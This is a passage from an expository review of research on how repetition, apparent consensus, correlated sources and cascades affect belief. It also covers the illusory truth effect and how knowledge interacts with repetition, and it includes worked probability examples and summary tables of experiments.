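or 2%. Yet the second may well sound more convincing, because it supplies a cause, and Connell and Keane found that people give their highest plausibility ratings to events with a causal link. The link is indeed strong, since a theft raises the chance of failure from 10% to 40%. But the 40% applies only to hospitals where a theft has occurred. A person who judges the story by how well its parts hang together is responding to something like the 40% and overlooking the 5%.

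A story becomes less probable with every uncertain step added to it. If a forecast has five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening once the previous ones have, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten such steps, it is about 11%. The story can still seem plausible because each step may seem likely.

Some psychologists reply that many respondents read the question differently and so made no error. Next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement", "bank teller" may seem to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by changing the first option to a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement, and 57% still ranked the combination higher, compared with 85% for the original wording. This reading therefore probably explains some of the answers but not most of them.

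Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that people often take "probable" to mean something like "plausible" or "credible", in which case they are giving a sensible answer to the question as they understood it. When researchers ask instead how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers, far fewer people give a higher number for feminist bank tellers. This is a good defence of the respondents' reasoning, but it implies that a more plausible description can be less probable. People who use plausibility to decide what to believe will be misled in such cases.

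When people compare a claim with a more specific version of it, the added detail therefore makes the specific version seem more plausible, even though it cannot be more probable. This rule does not extend to claims from different speakers. A technician who reports that the hospital's computers failed after a thief used a stolen password may be more believable than a passer-by who says only that they failed, because the detail suggests that the technician has seen the evidence. Even then, the technician's full account cannot be more probable than the claim within it that the computers failed.

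## Whether repeated reports are independent of one another

People who trust repetition and people who distrust it can agree that several independent reports of a claim are good evidence, and that copies of one report add little evidence beyond the original. They can still disagree about how often repeated reports are independent and whether listeners notice when they are not.

### Independent reports and copies

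Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true because half the claims of its kind are true. A source that is right 70% of the time calls 70% of true claims and 30% of false claims "true". By Bayes' theorem, each independent report of "true" multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33.

One report of "true" raises the chance that a claim is true from 50% to 70%. Three such reports, if independent, raise it to about 93%, or odds of 12.7 to 1. But if the second and third speakers copied the first, they would have said the same thing whether the claim was true or false, so their reports don't change the odds and the chance stays at 70%.

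Many reports are partly dependent. Two journalists may work from the same press release, for instance, while one of them also telephones another scientist. In general, a further report multiplies the odds by

P(report | earlier reports, claim true) / P(report | earlier reports, claim false).

If each later report has a 50% chance of being a copy of the first, this factor is 0.85/0.65, or about 1.31, compared with 2.33 for an independent report. Each such report therefore adds some evidence, and many of them together can add a lot.

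Reports can also be dependent because they rest on the same data. Suppose a dataset points to the right answer 80% of the time, and each analyst reads it correctly five times in six. A single analyst is right 70% of the time, but no number of agreeing analysts can raise the chance of a right answer above 80%, because they cannot correct a misleading dataset.

| Agreeing reports | All independent | Later reports copied half the time | All from the same data | All copies of the first |
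|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 84% | 75% | 78% | 70% |
| 3 | 93% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| 10 | over 99% | 96% | 80% | 70% |

A listener who hears three people agree may therefore have anything from strong evidence to no more than one person's word.

### Mistaking one voice for many

Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, tested whether people confuse how often they hear an opinion with how many people hold it. In one experiment, 177 students read comments from a supposed discussion among New Jersey homeowners about preserving open land. Students who read one comment estimated that 57% of the state's homeowners favoured preservation. Those who read three similar comments from one man estimated 66%, and those who read the three comments from three different people estimated 72%.

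Weaver and colleagues say that, on average across their studies, one person expressing an opinion three times had 90% of the influence of three people. That figure seems to compare the ratings rather than the increases in them. In the homeowner experiment, one man repeating his opinion raised the estimate by 9 points and three speakers raised it by 15, so the increase from repetition was about 60% of the increase from three speakers.

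Forgetting who spoke does not fully explain the effect. In another experiment, 305 students read an e-mail from a member of an invented Belgian political party. The e-mail appeared either once or three times, apparently because of the e-mail software. Students who saw one copy estimated support for the writer's view at 38%, while those who saw three estimated it at 44%. The difference remained among the 271 students who correctly reported that the messages were identical and came from one person.

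Knowing a group's opinion protected people from the effect of repetition, but not for long. Repetition did not change students' estimates of opinion in the Republican Party, whose position they probably knew. At Princeton, students knew that the student body opposed professional schools. Repeated comments in favour of such schools did not change their estimates of student opinion when they answered straight away, but did affect the estimates of other students who spent about five minutes reading an unrelated article first. People usually have far longer than that to forget where they heard a technical claim.

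These experiments measured how popular an opinion seemed, not whether people thought it was true. In *Illusory Consensus Effect*, Sutton (2025) describes a similar finding by Jalbert and Pillai that people who encounter information repeatedly give higher estimates of how many others believe or already know it. Someone who takes popularity as evidence may therefore count the same repetition twice, once because the claim feels familiar and again because many people seem to believe it.

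In the third experiment of Pillai and Fazio's *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, 227 people saw some news headlines three times, always beside a photograph of the same person, who had shared them. They saw other headlines in three different wordings, each beside a different person. They later rated the headlines shared by one person at 3.81 on a six-point truth scale, those shared by three people at 3.82, and new headlines at 3.64.

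Participants had largely lost track of the sources. In the second experiment, they estimated on average that 1.9 people had shared the headlines that came from one person, and that 2.1 had shared the headlines that came from three. But their equal ratings are not clearly a mistake. Strangers who share a news story have seldom investigated it themselves, so three may provide little more evidence than one.

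### The illusion of consensus

*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) describes Harvey and colleagues' study of blogs that deny climate change. More than 80% of the blogs relied on the same person, who claimed to be an expert on polar bears but had done no relevant research. A reader who visited several of these blogs could easily mistake them for independent sources.

Yousif and colleagues ran five experiments, with 240 people each, to find out whether readers notice a shared source. In the first, some people read four articles predicting that Japan's economy would improve and one predicting that it would not. The four favourable articles cited either four different experts or the same expert. A comparison group read only one article on each side. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the favourable prediction on a 100-point scale.

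| Claim | Increase with four different sources | Increase with one source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's economy will improve (news articles) | 15 points | 13 points |
| Sweden should adopt a tax policy (student essays) | 12 points | 11 points |
| Japan's economy will improve (people identified the sources before rating) | 14 points | 11 points |
| A bear was on a school campus | 23 points | 4 points |

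For the economic claims, four articles citing one expert were almost as persuasive as four articles citing different experts. The researchers call this failure to distinguish the two kinds of agreement the *illusion of consensus*. Inattention probably doesn't explain it, since most people could pick out the names of the sources they had seen.

In the remaining experiment, Yousif and colleagues first asked people which kind of agreement was more believable. Half chose agreement among different sources, 16% chose agreement based on one source, and a third saw no difference. Even among people who chose different sources, the two kinds of agreement did not differ significantly in their effect. But the increases were 20 points for different sources and 14 for one source, and fewer than 80 people were in this comparison, so these people may have partly discounted the shared source.

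In the bear experiment, readers gave little weight to four articles that all relied on one student's sighting. The obvious difference from the economic claims is that each student either saw a bear or did not, whereas economists who reach the same conclusion may have used the same statistics. A reader who assumes the economists shared statistics has less reason to prefer four of them to one, but should also be less impressed by the four. Yet confidence in the economic claims rose by more than ten points whether the articles relied on four economists or one.

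Readers may have had other reasons for their confidence. Four journalists might choose the same expert because she is the best in her field. The economic articles on one side all gave much the same information, so a reader who judged the argument and ignored the names would rate both sets alike. That would explain why the two groups agreed with each other, but not why they were more confident than people who had read the argument once, which familiarity could explain.

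### When people discount a shared source

*Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes, 2022) proposes that the illusion arises when people are unsure whether the original sources are independent. In the first experiment, according to Open Forum's *Breaking the "illusion of consensus"*, the researchers told some participants that the experts had used different data and methods. These participants found agreement among several experts more convincing than repeated reports of one expert's view.

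Two further experiments, with 200 and 365 people, used tweets about an invented election. Four tweets predicted that one candidate would win, and a fifth predicted the opposite. The four cited either the same polling company or four different ones. People were more convinced by four different polls, but they did not completely discount the repeated poll.

Most people know that a second poll questions a new set of voters, so independence is unusually easy to see in polling. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2022), in *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear*, tested a more varied set of 12 claims, such as that narcissists are more politically engaged. Participants read four social media posts that all took the same side and shared either one news report or four different ones. The number of reports made no detectable difference in two experiments, with 111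 and 109 people.

In a third experiment, with 105 people, the posters said they had formed their opinions after reading the research. Posts from different sources now persuaded people more than posts from a single source when they supported a claim, but the reverse seemed true when they opposed it. Overall, the evidence that independence had an effect was weak, since a statistical model that included it predicted the ratings hardly better than one without it.

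Alister and colleagues suggest that ignoring a shared source can be sensible. People often post an article they have not read because it agrees with what they already think. Four people who post the same article may therefore have four separate reasons for their view, and a reader can learn little from the article about whether those reasons are independent.

People may also need to see more repetition before they distinguish one expert cited repeatedly from several different experts. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed people up to ten posts in favour of genetically modified crops, citing either the same expert or a different expert each time. After four favourable posts, confidence was similar in both groups. As people saw more, it kept rising with different experts but levelled off with the single expert. A second experiment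 with posts against the crops produced much the same pattern.

Those two experiments used only one topic, and their analyses included 132 and 146 people. The researchers excluded participants who had badly misremembered the sources, so the results apply mainly to people who noticed who was speaking. Connor Desai and colleagues cite another study, by Alister and colleagues, in which only 23% of people consistently preferred independent sources.

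### Correlation neglect

Economists use the term *correlation neglect* for treating related pieces of information as if they were independent. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, studied it using a numerical task, so the right answer could be calculated. Participants estimated an unknown quantity from signals that were accurate on average. In the correlated version, they saw one signal directly and received the others through intermediaries, who had averaged each with the first.

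Suppose the four original signals are 10, 20, 30 and 40, so the best estimate is their average, 25. A participant sees the 10, followed by 15, 20 and 25, because each intermediary has averaged the 10 with one of the other signals. To recover the original 20, the participant has to double the 15 and subtract 10. Someone who averages the four visible numbers gets 17.5, which gives the first signal a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%.

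Enke and Zimmermann found that many participants made this kind of error, though others handled the problem correctly. Most could do the arithmetic. They did better when the researchers simplified the problem or drew attention to the original signals, which suggests that they often didn't notice that a correction was needed.

News readers are normally worse off because they do not know the formula that connects one report to another. Someone who finds the same statistic about AI in five articles may have to trace it back through each article to learn whether all five took it from the same source.

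### Whether the number of people who agree is evidence

Philosophers disagree about whether people who rely on someone else's opinion can add evidence by agreeing with it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a novice choosing between experts who disagree should side with the larger group. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says. If they would accept the guru's claim whether or not it was true, their agreement gives the novice no further reason to believe it.

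Such a follower is certain to agree whether the claim is true or false, so the factor in the formula for a further report is 1, and adding more followers does not change the result. Goldman counts another person's agreement, even without complete independence, if it is at least somewhat more likely when the claim is true than when it is false.

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle is not generally true and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. One objection to the principle is that followers who know nothing about the claim may still have chosen their guru well, because they are good at recognising a reliable expert.

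Suppose half of all experts are right 90% of the time and the other half are right 50% of the time. A novice who cannot tell them apart should trust a randomly chosen expert's claim at 70%. Now suppose that a certain layperson would choose to follow 60% of the good experts but only 20% of the poor ones. Learning that this person follows the expert raises the chance that the expert is good from 50% to 75%, and the chance that the claim is true to

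0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 80%.

The follower has not examined the claim, but the novice has still learned something from the follower's choice of expert. If the novice already knew about that choice, Goldman says, hearing the follower agree with one more claim would add nothing.

Jennifer Lackey (2013) argues in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* that people who depend on others for information can still evaluate it for themselves. For example, a doctor who hears about a drug's side effect from a colleague may accept the report only after considering whether it fits what she has seen in her own patients. If she would accept 90% of true reports and 60% of false ones, her acceptance multiplies the odds that the report is true by 1.5, which would raise a 70% chance to 78%.

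Goldman, Coady and Lackey can all accept the arithmetic. They disagree about whether a person's agreement with a claim is worthless as evidence when it depends on someone else's word. Coady and Lackey seem right that it isn't always worthless, but Goldman's conclusion holds for people who would repeat the claim whether or not it was true.

Critical listeners help a non-expert only if the non-expert can tell which claims they rejected as well as which they accepted. If ten doctors hear a claim and three repeat it, the silence of the other seven may be evidence against it. A non-expert who sees only the three will overestimate the claim's support.

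### Cascades

People can stop adding evidence even if each of them reasons sensibly. Suppose people take turns saying whether a claim is true. Each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time and has heard what everyone before them said. If the first two follow their own evidence and both say "true", the third should also say "true", even if their own evidence points the other way, because two reports outweigh one. The same is true for everyone who speaks after them.

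Of the thousand people who have spoken, only the first two revealed any evidence of their own. The claim therefore has an 84% chance of being true, the same as after two independent reports. This is called an *information cascade*. A newcomer who treats all thousand reports as independent will be almost certain of the claim, even though such a claim is false about one time in six.

Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe a similar process that can increase public belief in a danger. It relies partly on the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A few vivid reports make the danger easy to imagine, so more people think it likely and talk about it. Their talk leads to more coverage, which makes the danger even easier to imagine. Kuran and Sunstein call this cycle an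 *availability cascade*.

Concern for reputation can strengthen a cascade. People who doubt a reported danger may keep quiet, or say they are worried, because they do not want to seem ignorant or callous. Others then hear less disagreement than exists. Activists, companies or officials may also start a cascade deliberately by publicising the cases that best serve their cause.

One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to a buried chemical waste dump. In the late 1970s, reports of illness there became national news, and the government eventually moved hundreds of families away. Kuran and Sunstein argue that public alarm grew far beyond what the evidence of harm to residents supported.

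They also accept that such a campaign can do good by drawing attention to a real but neglected danger. A cascade can begin with a true claim as easily as a false one, and the attention may lead researchers to collect new evidence. Until they do, the growing number of people repeating the claim is weak evidence that it is true.

Richardson et al. (2025) describe the experimental evidence on how well people guard against cascades as mixed. They suggest that people can use their everyday understanding of social pressure to recognise when a cascade might occur, for instance when speakers may be agreeing with a group to win its favour. But a person who hears a claim only after it has become popular may have no way of knowing who spoke first or who kept quiet.

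## Whether repetition can make an implausible claim believable

Experiments suggest that repetition may raise belief even in claims that seem absurd, though not by enough to make many people accept them. Before these experiments, psychologists had long assumed that repetition makes no difference to such claims. Dechêne and colleagues wrote in their 2010 meta-analysis that repetition increases belief only in ambiguous statements, because people judge other statements by what they know.

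### False headlines and absurd statements

In *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) tested the assumption with statements that almost nobody believes. In their first study, 409 people rated how interesting they found half of a set of statements. After a short questionnaire, they rated the truth of the whole set from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true).

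| Statements | Example | New | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be true | There are more than fifty stars in the universe | 5.66 | 5.59 |
| Unfamiliar and true | Billy the Kid's last name was Bonney | 3.79 | 4.12 |
| Unfamiliar and false | Angel Falls is located in Brazil | 3.39 | 3.77 |
| Known to be false | The earth is a perfect square | 1.11 | 1.13 |

Repetition clearly raised the ratings of unfamiliar statements but had no significant effect on the others. The result for absurd statements comes from only four items, and each person had seen two of them before, but it is precise enough to rule out an average rise in ratings of more than about a tenth of a point.

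False news headlines gave a different result. In the second study, 949 people saw 12 headlines in the format of Facebook posts, half of them false, and then rated these and 12 new ones on a four-point scale. They rated new false headlines at 1.65 on average and repeated ones at 1.77. The number of people whose average rating was above the midpoint rose from 38 for new false headlines to 73 for repeated ones, still under 8% of participants. In a third study, people who returned after a week rated new false headlines at 1.60, those they had seen once at 1.66 and those they had seen twice at 1.70.

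Pennycook and colleagues concluded that repetition does not make extremely implausible claims more believable, but that it does work on claims with even a little plausibility. However, an average rating of 1.11 is close to the scale's minimum of 1. Someone who went from completely certain that the earth is not square to very slightly less certain would probably still choose 1. The study therefore could not distinguish between repetition having no effect on a claim and making it slightly more believable.

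### How an equal boost can look unequal

Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019) examined this possibility with a simulation. They assumed that every claim has a certain plausibility, *p*, and that people's impressions of the claim vary around it. A person answers "true" if their impression is above a threshold. Repetition adds a boost, *f*, to the plausibility. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, show that the simulation is equivalent to two equations:

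P("true" | new) = Φ((*p* − 0.5)/σ)

P("true" | repeated) = Φ((*p* + *f* − 0.5)/σ)

Here Φ is the share of a standard normal curve below a given point, 0.5 is the threshold, and σ is the spread of people's impressions, also set at 0.5. The table shows the results when every claim gets the same boost, using the smallest and largest boosts in the simulation.

| "True" answers when new | After a boost of 0.1 | After a boost of 0.4 |
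|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7% | 6.4% |
| 5% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| 20% | 26.1% | 48.3% |
| 50% | 57.9% | 78.8% |
| 80% | 85.1% | 95.0% |
| 99% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The smaller boost raises acceptance by about eight percentage points for a claim that half of people accept, but by less than one point for a claim that 1% accept. Hardly anyone is just below the threshold for accepting an absurd claim, so a small boost pushes few people over it. Nearly everyone already accepts an obvious truth, so few people are left to push over. The gain therefore forms an inverted U when plotted against the share of "true" answers, averaged over new and repeated statements, with its peak at 50%.

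The simulation also covered boosts that vary with plausibility. The peak falls below 50% if implausible claims gain more from repetition, and above 50% if plausible claims or those in the middle of the range gain more. Fazio and colleagues used the position of the peak to test whether the boost is constant.

The study used 80 statements, eight from each tenth of the range from almost universally rejected to almost universally accepted. Online, 503 people rated how interesting 40 of the statements were, then judged whether each of the 80 was true. They called 52% of the repeated statements true, compared with 48% of the new ones. The gains formed an inverted U that peaked at 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.59). This interval includes 0.5, where the peak would be expected if repetition gave every statement the same boost.

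Plausibility explained only 17% of the variation in the gains, so statements of similar plausibility often gained quite different amounts. Fazio and colleagues also caution that they averaged across people, and that some participants called even the most implausible statements true. Suppose one person in five is undecided about a statement and answers "true" half the time, while everyone else is certain it is false. About 10% of people will call it true. If repetition raises the undecided people's "true" answers from 50% to 58% and affects nobody else, the overall share rises to nearly 12%. The average would then show a small gain for an implausible statement, although nobody who found it implausible had changed their mind.

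The headline study partly tests this, because a headline's plausibility depended on the reader's politics. Among people who saw no warning labels, false headlines that suited their politics averaged 1.78 when new and 1.93 when repeated. False headlines that went against their politics averaged 1.60 when new and 1.72 when repeated. The increases were similar despite the different starting points, but political sympathy is only part of what makes a headline plausible.

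### Five exposures and a finer scale

If repetition slightly increases belief in absurd claims, a more sensitive experiment should detect it. Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, took the 16 least plausible statements from the 2019 experiment, including claims that elephants run faster than cheetahs and that Benjamin Franklin lived 150 years. They showed each of 232 participants eight of these statements five times each, then asked them to rate all 16 on a scale from −50 (definitely false) to 50 (definitely true).

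New statements were rated −43.6 on average and repeated ones −41.2. The difference was statistically significant but only 2.4 points on a 100-point scale, and both averages were far below the midpoint. Participants had become slightly less sure that the statements were false. Barratt (2022) reports in *Repetition can make even the most bizarre claims seem more true* that the changes were largest for less extreme statements, such as that an earthquake causes a monsoon. A person who knows little about weather might well be unsure about that claim, so the average may overstate the effect on claims as absurd as a square earth.

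Lacassagne and colleagues changed both the number of exposures and the scale, so they cannot tell which change made the effect visible. The experiment also doesn't show what a single exposure would do.

Only 53% of the participants gave repeated statements higher ratings, while 19% rated repeated and new statements exactly the same and 28% rated repeated ones lower. Lacassagne and colleagues suggest that some people may have taken familiarity as a sign of falsehood, as Unkelbach's participants learned to do. This would make sense in an experiment where every statement was absurd. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* also found that some people believed repeated headlines less when most of what they had seen was false.

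Chance could also produce many of the reversed scores, since each score is based on only eight repeated statements and eight different new ones. Lacassagne and colleagues report that the average among people with negative scores was significantly below zero, but this doesn't rule out chance, because any group selected for negative scores will have a negative average. The people who scored exactly zero rated both kinds of statement at −49.7, almost the lowest possible rating. Repetition may have changed their belief too little for them to move their answer from the end of the scale.

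### Comparing the constant boost with its rivals

Fazio and colleagues tested only the location of the curve's peak. Aktepe and Heck point out that a boost that is largest for claims in the middle of the range can produce a peak at about 0.55, well inside the confidence interval. When they simulated data with a small boost of this kind, the 2019 test correctly rejected a constant boost only 12% of the time. Its failure to reject a constant boost in the real data is therefore weak evidence that the boost is constant.

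Aktepe and Heck instead fitted the whole curve under each of the four assumptions. Their Bayesian model with a constant boost makes the same basic prediction as the simulation, but they could compare it directly with individual answers. The model allows for some people saying "true" more readily than others, and for some statements gaining more from repetition than would be expected from their plausibility.

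They compared the versions using Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one model than under another. The 2019 data favoured the constant boost by more than 1,000 to 1 over a boost that grows with plausibility, by more than 10,000 to 1 over one that shrinks with plausibility, and by about 56 to 1 over one that peaks at middling plausibility. This last model is closest to the old assumption that repetition works only on ambiguous claims.

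The figure of 56 to 1 is weaker evidence than it appears, because a Bayes factor depends partly on how large a boost the researchers assume before they fit the model. Aktepe and Heck chose these assumptions so that all four versions implied about the same average effect. For the boost that peaks in the middle, they assumed a size of about 0.38 but estimated 0.12 from the data, and this mismatch counts heavily against that version. For the constant boost, the assumed and estimated sizes were much closer, at 0.11 and 0.07. When Aktepe and Heck used the same assumption for every version, the Bayes factor fell to between 0.4 and 1.8, which favours neither the peaked nor the constant boost.

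A second set of data, from an experiment in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, gave firmer support. These data favoured the constant boost over the boost that peaks in the middle by more than 100 to 1, whichever assumption Aktepe and Heck used. They also checked how well each version predicted answers left out of the fitting. The constant boost again did best, but its lead over two of the rivals was less than two standard errors. A constant boost is the best-supported description so far, though the evidence for it comes mostly from one of the two experiments.

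### What an equal boost means

Whether repetition increases belief in all claims equally depends partly on the scale. In the table of simulated answers, a boost of 0.1 multiplies the odds of a "true" answer by about 1.4 when half of people accept the claim and by about 1.7 when 1% do. The boost is the same size for all claims on the model's scale, but it is larger for ambiguous claims in percentage points and larger for extreme ones in odds. Aktepe and Heck note that no experiment can establish the exact shape of the curve linking inner plausibility to people's answers.

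The inverted U is also compatible with sensible reasoning, because under Bayes' theorem the same evidence changes a probability near 50% more than one near 0% or 100%. People may therefore be taking repetition into account even when they judge absurd claims, where its effect is small, and its larger effect on ambiguous claims need not be a mistake.

True-or-false answers also don't show whether people believe a repeated claim more or just have a lower threshold for saying "true", because in the equations, raising a claim's plausibility by *f* has the same effect as lowering the threshold by *f*. Response times can help separate the two explanations. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* reports an experiment with 75 people that used a diffusion model, in which a person accumulates evidence until they have enough to answer. Repetition made people accumulate evidence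 faster and biased them toward answering "true", so both explanations may be partly right.

### How far repetition could carry an absurd claim

The estimates allow a rough calculation of how many people repetition could persuade. Aktepe and Heck analysed two datasets and found a boost of 0.07 in one and 0.16 in the other. In Hassan and Barber's experiments, the first presentation produced about half the increase seen after as many as 27 presentations. If the same holds on this model's scale, many repetitions would roughly double the boost.

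| "True" answers when new | After one earlier encounter | After many |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% to 2.3% | 2% to 5% |
| 50% | 55% to 63% | 61% to 74% |

These figures are approximate because they combine experiments with different statements and participants. They suggest that almost everyone would still reject an absurd claim after many repetitions. Among millions of people, however, a rise from 1% to 2% or more could add tens of thousands of believers.

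Outside the laboratory, repetition is also seldom the only thing that makes a claim seem true. A friend may vouch for an absurd claim, or a video may seem to prove it. Either could move the claim toward the middle of the plausibility range, where the same boost from repetition would change many more answers.

### Unfamiliar technical claims

Non-experts often have no strong reason to accept or reject a technical claim, so they may rate it near the middle of the scale. Aktepe and Heck give an example of an ambiguous statement: "Proxima Centauri is the closest exoplanet to the Earth." It is false because Proxima Centauri is a star, but most non-astronomers would probably not notice. The unfamiliar trivia in the first study by Pennycook and colleagues also started near the middle, with averages of 3.79 and 3.39 on a scale whose midpoint is 3.5.

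If non-experts call a technical claim true about 50% of the time, repetition should change their answers about as much as it can change anyone's. A specialist who recognises that the claim is false might call it true 5% of the time. With the boosts that Aktepe and Heck estimated, one earlier encounter would raise the specialist's rate to between 7% and 9%, and the non-expert's to between 55% and 63%. This difference could arise even if the specialist is no better at resisting repetition, because the same boost changes a percentage less when it starts near zero.

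This is an inference from experiments with trivia and news, which did not compare specialists with non-experts on technical claims. It also doesn't apply to every technical claim, because some true ones, such as that air has weight, conflict with intuition. These may seem quite implausible at first, in which case the same boost from repetition would persuade fewer people. Whether knowledge itself reduces the boost is a separate question.

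For claims that do start near the middle, plausibility does little to stop repetition from making a falsehood more believable. In the first study by Pennycook and colleagues, participants rated new true trivia 0.40 points higher than new false trivia, so they could partly tell them apart. Seeing false statements once before raised their rating to 3.77, almost the same as the 3.79 for new true statements.

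## Whether knowledge, attention or warnings protect against repetition

Almost everyone can immediately reject the claim that the earth is square, but people are less sure of much else they know. Someone who learned at school that the Pacific is the largest ocean may still hesitate over a confident claim that the Atlantic is the largest, or accept it without searching their memory.

### Falsehoods that people know to be false

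In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) tested whether knowing the facts stops repetition from raising belief in a statement. They mixed statements that most people know to be true or false with statements that few people know about, and repeated some of each kind. Repetition raised belief in both kinds. At the end, participants answered multiple-choice questions to check which facts each person knew. People who could pick the right answer still rated the matching falsehood as truer if they had seen it before.

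Testing knowledge last was a weakness. Reading "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" could have led some participants who knew the right answer to choose the Atlantic in the final test, and the researchers would then have counted them as never having known it. Fazio (2020), in *Repetition Increases Perceived Truth Even for Known Falsehoods*, avoided this problem by testing knowledge before the experiment began, and again found that repetition made known falsehoods seem truer.

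### Whether people rely on ease before knowledge

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues explained their result with a model in which people can judge a statement by how easy it is to process, without using what they know. If they rely on ease, they answer "true" at once. Otherwise, they search memory for the answer. In the rival model, people search memory first and rely on ease only if they find nothing. In both models, people guess if neither ease nor memory gives them an answer.

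Let *K* be the probability that a search of memory finds the right answer, *F* the probability of relying on ease, and *G* the probability of guessing "true". If knowledge comes first,

P("true" | true statement) = *K* + (1 − *K*)[*F* + (1 − *F*)*G*]

P("true" | false statement) = (1 − *K*)[*F* + (1 − *F*)*G*].

If ease comes first,

P("true" | true statement) = *F* + (1 − *F*)[*K* + (1 − *K*)*G*]

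P("true" | false statement) = *F* + (1 − *F*)(1 − *K*)*G*.

The following table assumes that *K* is 80% for statements people know about and zero for the rest, that half of all guesses are "true", and that repetition raises *F* from zero to 20%.

| "True" answers | New | Repeated, if knowledge comes first | Repeated, if ease comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known truth | 90% | 92% | 92% |
| Known falsehood | 10% | 12% | 28% |
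| Unknown truth | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Unknown falsehood | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The two models differ only for known falsehoods. Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, point out that this difference determines whether repetition impairs discrimination between true and false statements. If knowledge comes first, the gap between the rates of "true" answers for true and false statements equals *K*, whatever the value of *F*, so repetition changes only response bias. If ease comes first, the gap is (1 − *F*)*K*. In the example, it shrinks from 80 points to 64, so repetition makes knowledgeable people worse at telling true from false.

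The model that puts ease first fitted the 2015 data, and its rival did not. However, Schmidt and Heck caution that nobody had properly tested whether *F* measures ease. *F* could also include recognition of the statement, or anything else that repetition changes.

### The challenge of 2025

Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, argue that the original comparison was unfair to the model that puts knowledge first because it assumed that people retrieve what they know equally often for true and false statements. A true statement closely resembles the fact stored in memory, so it is a good reminder of that fact. A false statement is a poorer reminder, and a person who does recall the fact must then notice the conflict. When Shechter and Klauer reanalysed seven datasets and let *K*, the probability of retrieving knowledge, be lower for false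 statements, the two models did about equally well.

They also doubt that the people tested in 2015 knew the "known" falsehoods very well. A falsehood could count as known even if only 60% of people in an earlier survey had answered correctly. The multiple-choice test may also have overstated knowledge, because it showed the right answer beside the wrong one, whereas someone judging a falsehood by itself has to come up with the right answer.

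The best test therefore uses falsehoods that people reject with confidence. In Shechter and Klauer's first experiment, 198 people judged whether statements were true. Repetition raised the number of "true" answers by 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for implausible ones. The model that puts knowledge first fitted these results well, while the other model fitted them badly.

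In the second experiment, 126 students in Freiburg read either a helpful or an irrelevant hint before each statement. For the false claim that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine, a helpful hint was that helicopters require fuel while gliders do not. Helpful hints made people much better at telling true statements from false ones but did not significantly change the effect of repetition. The model in which knowledge comes first again fitted better than the other model, although a statistical test rejected it too (p = 0.001). Repetition also had a larger effect on true statements than on false ones, which neither model predicts.

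These experiments weaken the idea that ease regularly overrides firm knowledge, but they do not show that knowledge protects completely. Repetition still had a small, significant effect on implausible falsehoods. The effect was smaller for these claims, but the constant boost in the 2019 simulation by Fazio, Rand and Pennycook would also produce that difference, since few people are close to accepting them.

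Schmidt and Heck tested both models in three further experiments, varying the share of true statements in the test phase. Their results suggest that repetition makes people worse at telling true statements from false ones, as expected if people use ease before knowledge. But they could not reject the knowledge-first model once they let knowledge differ for true and false statements, the assumption Shechter and Klauer defend. Whether people use ease or knowledge first therefore remains unsettled.

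The dispute matters most for specialists and for people who have learned a fact but may forget to use it. When a non-expert knows nothing about a claim, *K* is zero and both models predict that repetition raises belief equally whether the claim is true or false.

### Ease and truth when the answer is unknown

If true claims were naturally easier to process, non-experts who trusted that ease would tend to favour the truth even without knowledge. Reber and Unkelbach suggested that this might be so because false statements fit less well with what people know. Nahon and colleagues (2021) tested the idea in five experiments with 712 people.

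In the first experiment, participants found true statements easier to read than false ones. A larger, preregistered replication found this difference only when people knew whether the statements were true. In further experiments, people also judged correct calculations easier to read and listen to than incorrect ones. The researchers conclude that ease is linked to what people believe to be true rather than to what is true.

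This partly supports Unkelbach's view that people learn to associate ease with truth. The association holds mainly for things a person already knows. A schoolchild who finds correct sums easier to read than incorrect ones can learn that ease suggests truth. But if the same person later reads two conflicting claims about battery chemistry, the true one may be no easier to read.

People with misconceptions may be worse off than people with no opinion. If statements are easier to process when people believe them, someone who thinks that coats produce heat should find that claim easier to process than the correct one. This is an inference, because the statements that felt easier in these experiments were both believed and true.

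### Climate claims among people who accept climate science

Many non-experts have no detailed knowledge of a subject but have a view about which side to trust. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* tested whether such a view is enough to protect people from the effect of repetition. American participants read claims typical of either climate scientists or climate sceptics. After 15 minutes of unrelated tasks, they rated the truth of repeated and new claims on a six-point scale. The main analyses included only people who accepted climate science.

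| Claims typical of | First experiment (47 people), new | First experiment, repeated | Second experiment (110 people), new | Second experiment, repeated |
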